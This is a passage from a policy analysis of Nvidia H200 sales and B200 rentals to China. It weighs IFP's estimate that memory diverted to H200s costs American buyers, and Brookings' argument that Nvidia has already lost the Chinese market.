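IFP assumes that memory makers can't produce more of this type of HBM, whatever the price, so it presents 1.7 as an upper limit. It also assumes that memory is the scarcest part and that Nvidia would otherwise put all of it into B200s for American users.

These assumptions were reasonable in early 2026. All three big HBM makers had sold their output for the year, and TSMC's advanced packaging lines were full. In March, while waiting for Beijing's approval, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newer Rubin chips, then restarted H200 production a few weeks later.

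The result changes a good deal if the assumptions are only partly true. IFP estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the delayed B200s would have been distributed the same way, American users would lose about 1.3 times what China gains. If only 59 percent of the memory would have gone into B200s for American users, their loss would equal China's gain.

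The calculation doesn't apply to the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had in stock in late 2025. Selling those to China would take chips from American customers only if those customers wanted to buy them. IFP found only weak evidence that they did, since worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Customers have since paid much more to renew rentals of Hopper chips, so that evidence is now stronger.

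#### Nvidia's position

Nvidia doesn't appear to have responded directly to the calculation, but it has in effect denied any diversion through the certifications in its licence applications.

Nvidia has little reason to use scarce memory for H200s unless it values its position in China enough to accept lower revenue. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at about $27,000 each, so 100,000 would bring in $2.7 billion. About the same amount of memory would supply 75,000 B200s, which would bring in $3.4 billion at IFP's average Blackwell price of about $46,000.

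Nvidia has also increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion to secure more supply, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments make a lasting loss of B200s less likely, but they don't immediately increase the supply of memory. While suppliers are sold out, Nvidia can get more memory only by taking it from other chip designers, many of whose customers are also American.

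Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China between January and early March 2026. At IFP's ratio, they used enough memory for 187,500 B200s, which would have provided about 2 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship that year. American customers may therefore have waited longer for their chips while H200s sat unused in Hong Kong. Any such delay results from Nvidia making the H200s, whether or not Chinese companies get to use them.

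### How rentals differ from sales

Rentals seem to fit the dependence argument better than sales do. ByteDance's engineers use CUDA on a rented B200 in Malaysia just as they would on one in Beijing, and the rent helps pay for more Nvidia chips. Chinese customs can't block the rented chips because they stay abroad, and Washington can end the rentals without leaving the chips in China.

But rentals also give Chinese companies more computing power, and they don't leave Ascend chips unsold while Huawei is short of chips. The critics' objection to H200 sales therefore applies equally to rentals. Because a rental can be ended, sensible customers will prepare to do without it, which makes renting a poor way to keep them dependent. The November 2026 rule gave Chinese companies a strong reason to start preparing.

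For the same gain in China's computing power, renting B200s to Chinese companies takes less from other customers than making new H200s for China. When chips are scarce, nobody else can use a B200 that a Chinese company is renting, so other customers lose as much computing power as China gains. With a new H200, they can lose 1.7 times as much as China gains, because its memory could have gone into a more powerful chip.

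Sales and rentals can also replace each other. IFP points out that Chinese companies might leave American cloud providers if they could buy their own chips. An H200 sold to ByteDance could then replace a chip rented from Oracle rather than one bought from Huawei, and China's total computing power, including what it rents, would grow by less than the computing power of the chips sold.

Losing access to rented Nvidia chips abroad should, by contrast, increase demand for both H200s and Ascends, which offers a test of the two arguments. If the critics are right, Huawei's prices may rise in 2027, but its shipments will grow only as fast as its memory supply allows. If shipments grow much faster, access to Nvidia chips abroad was probably holding Huawei back.

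### The claim that Nvidia has already lost China

Brookings argues that Washington can no longer choose whether to keep the Chinese market, because Beijing has stopped trusting American suppliers and will accept weaker AI models for a few years in return for a strong chip industry. Once Chinese chips are good enough, it argues, Chinese companies will have no reason to return to Nvidia. On this view, Beijing won't let China stay dependent on American chips even if the US sells it H200s.

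Brookings put the US share of China's AI chip market at exactly zero in June 2026. That contradicts IDC's figures, which give Nvidia 34 percent of chips shipped in the first half of the year. But 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC didn't say which products it counted or whether they included B200s and B300s, which Nvidia can't legally sell to China.

Nvidia's accounts show fewer than 36,000 licensed Hopper sales to China by late July, so nearly all of the 678,000 chips must have been others, such as weaker cards or smuggled chips. They would supply at most 200,000 H100e if they were all cards below the US threshold and 1.7 million if they were all B200s, compared with about 340,000 from Huawei's chips. Brookings was therefore right that Nvidia wasn't selling H200s to China, but wrong to infer that American chips had disappeared from the market.

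Beijing's decision in July to let in some H200s also counts against Brookings's argument. IFP had predicted something similar in October 2025, suggesting that Beijing might restrict Nvidia until buyers had used up Huawei's supply and then loosen the restrictions. McGuire's explanation, that Beijing was refusing the H20 to get Washington to allow better chips, has held up less well.

Brookings is more convincing about the period when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market than about the present. Huang says Chinese competitors have become "giants", according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Beijing can let in enough Nvidia chips to ease a shortage and still reserve most of the market for Chinese ones. If it does, Nvidia will have too few customers to keep most Chinese developers on its software, and H200 sales will remain too small to affect Chinese chipmakers much.

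The Brookings article is weakest on rentals. It calls their scale marginal and argues, citing Triolo, that Chinese companies can meet their needs with domestic chips. But by ChinaTalk's count two months earlier, rentals supplied more computing power than all Chinese-designed chips combined. Brookings also warns that extending controls to other countries would isolate American companies from the world market. That could still prove right, but it would be because cloud companies abroad lose important Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with calling rentals marginal.

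Some Chinese companies have reason to want Nvidia chips even when Huawei's Ascends are plentiful. Brookings notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI, and would rather not depend on it for chips. Nvidia could therefore keep some large customers if Beijing allowed it. But several of these companies are also designing their own chips, so over time Nvidia may lose orders to their chip units as well as to Huawei.
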